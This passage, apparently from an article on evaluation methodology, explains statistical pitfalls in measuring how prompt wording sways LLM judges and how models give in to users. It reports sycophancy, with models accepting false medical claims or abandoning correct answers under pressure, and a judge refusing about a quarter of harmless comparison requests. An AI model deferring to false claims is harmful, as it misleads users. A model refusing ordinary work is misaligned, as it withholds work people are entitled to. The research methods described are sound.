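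This subtraction has a drawback that follows from simple algebra. Suppose a judge flags an item with probability *p* under one frame and *q* under the other. Two answers under different frames disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Two answers under the same frame disagree, averaged over the frames, with probability *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*). The difference is

(*p* − *q*)².

If a frame moves a fifth of the items from never flagged to always flagged, the net shift and the excess flip rate are both 20 points. If it raises every item's chance of being flagged from 40 to 60 per cent, the net shift is still 20 points, but the excess flip rate is only 4, because two runs under the same frame already differ on 48 per cent of items.

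A noisy judge can therefore look stable. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 inside an agent harness that sent it items in batches of fifty. Its agreement across wordings on coherence fell from 79 to 56 per cent, but its agreement with itself fell further, from 99.8 to 68 per cent, so the measured effect of rewording shrank from 20.6 to 12.4 points. For this reason they do not interpret results from judges that agree with themselves less than 90 per cent of the time.

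### Why a thousand answers can count as two hundred

If the company writes five versions of each prompt, it gets 1,000 pairs of verdicts on the 200 comments. These are not 1,000 independent pieces of evidence. A sarcastic comment that confuses the moderator in one version will probably confuse it in the others, and the same holds for repeated runs and translations. With *m* answers per item and a correlation of *ρ* between them, the sample is worth its nominal size divided by

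1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

If the effects of the note on the same comment have a correlation of 0.5 across versions, the divisor is 3 and the 1,000 pairs carry about as much information as 333 independent ones. If the correlation is 1, they carry as much as 200. Running McNemar's test on all 1,000 would make the result look far more certain than it is.

Clustered resampling avoids the error. The analyst draws 200 comments at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and keeps all the answers to each comment together. The analyst repeats this about 2,000 times, recomputing the net shift each time, and uses the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the results as the interval. Drawing individual answers instead would break up the clusters and make the interval too narrow.

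Models form clusters too, because those from one company share training data and methods. The 25 judges in *JudgeSense* came from eight developers, one of which supplied seven. When Bellibatlu and colleagues treated the judges as independent, the loss from rewording clearly exceeded their two-point threshold on all four tasks, but when they grouped the judges by developer, it did so only for coherence and fact-checking.

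A mixed-effects model handles several kinds of cluster at once. For a yes/no outcome with probability *p*, it has the form

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = baseline + effect of the frame + *u* + *v*,

where *u* is how prone the particular question is to the outcome and *v* is how prone the particular model is. The analysis estimates how widely *u* and *v* vary. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a publication of the US standards agency NIST, recommend such models partly because they also estimate the difficulty of each item. The UK's AI Security Institute has a Bayesian version called HiBayES.

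### Medical questions that vary more than models

In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) used a mixed-effects model to study how often five open models accept a false medical claim. They took 500 questions from a collection based on US government health websites and wrote one false claim for each. The user stated the claim either along with the question (single-turn trials) or after the model had answered correctly (multi-turn trials). They also varied the user's profession, any invented evidence for the claim, and whether the prompt contained the verified answer. They ran every combination ten times, for a total of 1.2 million trials.

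| | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in which the model accepted the claim | 2.5% | 7.0% |
| Odds for a question one standard deviation above average | × 67 | × 16 |
| Odds for a model one standard deviation above average | × 3.2 | × 5.6 |

With a factor of 67, if models accept the false claim for an average question once in 1,000 trials, they would accept it about 6 per cent of the time for a question one standard deviation more prone, and 82 per cent of the time for one two standard deviations more prone. Each factor describes a difference of one standard deviation, not the gap between the highest and lowest. The models' raw single-turn rates still ranged from 0.15 to 4.5 per cent, and five models are too few to estimate their spread well. Each question also came with only one false claim, so a "prone" question may just be one with an unusually plausible claim.

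This is a reason to use more questions instead of more repetitions when the number of calls is fixed. If answers to the same question have a correlation of 0.5, then 5,000 calls give the equivalent of 99 independent answers when split into 50 questions with 100 answers each, and 909 when split into 500 questions with 10 answers each. A small set can also miss the prone questions. If one question in 20 is highly prone, a random set of 50 will contain none of them about 8 per cent of the time. Comparing two frames on the same questions needs fewer questions than estimating a rate, since each question's general proneness cancels out, but the effect of the frame may still differ between questions.

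The choice of topics also affects the overall result. Models accepted 16.6 per cent of false claims about epidemiology and risk factors, compared with 1.8 to 5.5 per cent in the four other categories. Epidemiology made up 9 per cent of the questions. If it had made up half, the overall rate for the same models would have been about 10 per cent instead of 4.7.

The study's estimates of frame effects are less certain than their narrow intervals suggest. The statistical model lets questions and language models differ in their baseline odds of acceptance, but assumes that each frame multiplies those odds by the same amount for all of them. In multi-turn trials, citing one invented study multiplied the odds of acceptance by an estimated 0.63, yet it cut the acceptance rate from 14.8 to 4.6 per cent in Mistral Small and raised it from 7.9 to 12.6 per cent in Qwen 2.5 72B. Letting the frame's effect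 vary between models and questions would give wider intervals that better reflect the uncertainty.

### Forced answers, refusals and biased graders

Software can easily score a one-word answer, but requiring one can change how the model responds. Gupta and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B gave in to users 60 per cent of the time with no format instruction and 80 per cent when the user's objection ended with an instruction to reply with a single letter. The number of permitted answers also affects the flip rate. In *JudgeSense*, much of the instability in coherence ratings came from one-point changes on a five-point scale. When the researchers reduced the ratings to "high" and "low", the effect of rewording fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. However, a two-option format can hide changes in confidence, because a judge whose confidence in "yes" drops from 95 to 55 per cent still answers "yes".

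Refusals can distort the measured effect of a frame, whether researchers count them as "no" or leave them out. For example, a judge might flag 20 of 100 items and clear 80 under one frame, then flag 20, clear 50 and refuse to judge 30 under another. If refusals count as "no", the frame seems to have no effect. If they are left out, the flag rate rises from 20 to 29 per cent. If the judge had answered every time under the second frame, the rate could have been anywhere from 20 to 50 per cent. It is better to report refusals as a separate outcome and give this range. In *JudgeSense*, Claude Sonnet refused about a quarter of requests to compare passages about COVID-19, while 23 of the 25 judges refused none.

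A reply that hits the length limit before reaching its verdict is different from a refusal, but poorly written software may count both as "no". In one of Ayyagari's pilot experiments, truncation made about 24 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts unreadable. Requiring the verdict in a separate field almost eliminated the problem. In tests of sycophancy, a truncated reply can be mistaken for resistance because it never adopts the user's answer.

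Using another language model as the grader avoids some of these problems, but the grader may have the same bias as the model it grades. Ping and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B to score all five models, including itself, and its own multi-turn acceptance rate was the lowest, at 0.4 per cent. The grader also read the user's objection, which could have swayed it too. Its verdicts agreed well with two human raters on a sample of 480 trials (a kappa of 0.87), which makes a large error unlikely, but the researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out a systematic bias. A stricter check would compare the grader with human raters separately for each frame and each model.

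Graders can also define sycophancy too broadly. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) object to benchmarks that count sympathy for a user's feelings as sycophancy, and they score sympathy separately from agreement with the user's claim.

### How much prompt sensitivity comes from scoring

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how answers are scored. They gave seven models questions from six tests, using 12 templates that varied the instructions, option labels and requested answer format. Conventional software for scoring multiple-choice questions often ignores the model's written answer and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options. With this method, Gemma 2's accuracy on a science test ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points.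 When a second language model compared Gemma's written answers with the answer key, the standard deviation was half a point.

The ranking of the four open models also became much more stable: the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On open questions, the conventional score counted shared words, so "Fifty years" earned only half credit when the answer key had "50 years". Better software can fix this without a language model. On mathematics problems, a program that recognised equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the LLM judge's.

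But many individual answers can change while the average stays stable, and the human check by Hua and colleagues found some that did. People graded answers to 50 questions from each test under all 12 templates. The answers were all right or all wrong for 73 per cent of the questions, and mixed for the other 27 per cent. Like strict accuracy, this measure becomes harder to satisfy as templates are added, but rigid matching cannot explain the mixed results, because people did the grading.

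*JudgeSense* provides more direct evidence against the scoring explanation. Its fact-checking prompts all asked for "yes" or "no", and each answer meant the same thing in both wordings, so the scoring software had almost nothing to misread. Rewording still lowered agreement by 5.7 points beyond the noise floor. Bellibatlu and colleagues also point out that if an LLM judge replaces rigid software, the result depends on the judge's own sensitivity to wording. That risk is smaller in the experiments by Hua and colleagues, where the judge only had to compare an answer with a key.

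The names of the labels can also affect a judge's verdicts. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reports that a judge's two runs on the same prompt agreed almost perfectly (a kappa of 0.91 to 0.95 for its main verdict). Agreement fell to 0.68 after an equivalent rewording, and to 0.57 when neutral codes replaced the label names while the definitions stayed the same.

Results from ordinary benchmarks are more mixed. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found that a single change that preserved a prompt's meaning altered the ranking of models in 63 per cent of cases, and that such changes accounted for up to half the variance in a model's results. Typos, spacing and added characters caused most of the loss in accuracy. Paraphrases lowered accuracy by no more than 1.2 points in seven of eight models, and by 5.7 points in GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.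 The study ran each prompt only once, so its variance figure includes the noise floor.

Scoring therefore explains many of the largest swings in average accuracy, but not why a judge answers a plain "yes" to two opposite questions, as GPT-5 did about the war-game response.

### What a comparison between domains requires

The published percentages below all describe how a model responds to wording or to a user, but they measure different things, so comparing them does not reliably show whether models are more easily swayed in one field than in another.

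| Study and domain | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| SycEval, mathematics | 57% | Answers that changed after an objection, including improvements |
| Ping and colleagues, medicine | 7% | Correct answers abandoned after one challenge |
| Seo and colleagues, general facts | 20% | Correct answers lost when the user suggested a wrong one |
| Awuni and colleagues, questions in African languages | 68% | Wrong option chosen at least once in three turns |
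| Hwang and colleagues, toxicity | 18% | Same answer to two opposite questions |
| Shahriar and colleagues, code | 25 points | Net rise in recall between two statements of consequences |

SycEval's figure is eight times that of Ping and colleagues, but the studies used different models and objections, and half of the medical trials gave the model the verified answer. The gap therefore does not show that models defer more readily about mathematics than about medicine. The direction of an effect can also differ between studies. SycEval found more sycophancy when the user spoke first, at least in mathematics, while Ping and colleagues found almost three times as much when the user spoke second.

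A fair comparison uses the same models, frames, answer format and scoring in every domain. *JudgeSense* comes close, and it shows how much the answer format can matter. With the original formats, rewording reduced agreement three times as much on coherence as on fact-checking. When both tasks had two answer options, the ratio was about 1.3. Using the same measure is not enough if the answers mean different things, as they might in Bhalla and Gligorić's debate questions, where "yes" may be ambiguous.

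The items also need to be similarly difficult for the models. A frame has most influence on close calls, so a set of borderline legal cases will show larger effects than a set of textbook diagnoses even if the model treats law and medicine alike. Keeping only the questions that a model first answered correctly does not remove this difference in difficulty. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) applied that filter to the same questions in six languages, and found that models tended to abandon more of their correct answers in the languages where they were more accurate. Researchers can estimate how close each call is by sampling the model several times without the frame, and then compare items with similar results.

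Floors and ceilings can hide an effect, as in the tag-question study, and also make the choice of scale important. When the user in the medical study claimed to be a physician instead of a layperson, DeepSeek's multi-turn acceptance rate rose from 9.8 to 20.8 per cent and Qwen3's from 0.9 to 5.1 per cent. The claim affected DeepSeek more in percentage points (11.0 against 4.2) but Qwen3 more in odds (a factor of 6.1 against 2.4). The same reversal can happen between domains with different baselines, so a ranking that holds on only one scale is weak evidence.

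Finally, comparing domains requires knowing the share of true cases in each test set. Suppose a frame makes a judge flag an extra 5 per cent of all true cases and an extra 20 per cent of all harmless ones. The net shift will be 12.5 points in a test set with equal numbers of each, and 18.5 points in one with 10 per cent true cases. Two domains could therefore differ by 6 points even though the judge behaves identically in both. Reporting the shift separately for true and harmless cases lets readers calculate the effect for the mix they expect in practice.

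### A checklist for published claims

Suppose a paper claims that leading questions change 20 per cent of a model's diagnoses, and that this makes medicine riskier than law. A reader can check the following:

1. **The denominator.** Is it 20 per cent of all cases, or only of those the model first diagnosed correctly?
2. **The direction.** How many diagnoses changed each way, and how many became right or wrong?
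3. **The noise floor.** How many diagnoses change when the same prompt runs twice with the same settings and software?
4. **The number of cases.** Do the "10,000 trials" come from thousands of patients or from 50, and does the margin of error treat each patient as a cluster?
5. **The wording.** Did the researchers try several leading questions, including some that suggest the opposite diagnosis, and what did they use as the neutral question?
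6. **The information.** Did the leading question contain anything that should have changed a doctor's mind?
7. **The missing answers.** What happened to refusals, cut-off replies and answers such as "it depends"?
8. **The grader.** If a language model scored the answers, did it see the leading question, and did people check its scores under each wording?
9. **The comparison.** Did the same models face the same kinds of question in law, with cases of similar difficulty and the same answer format?
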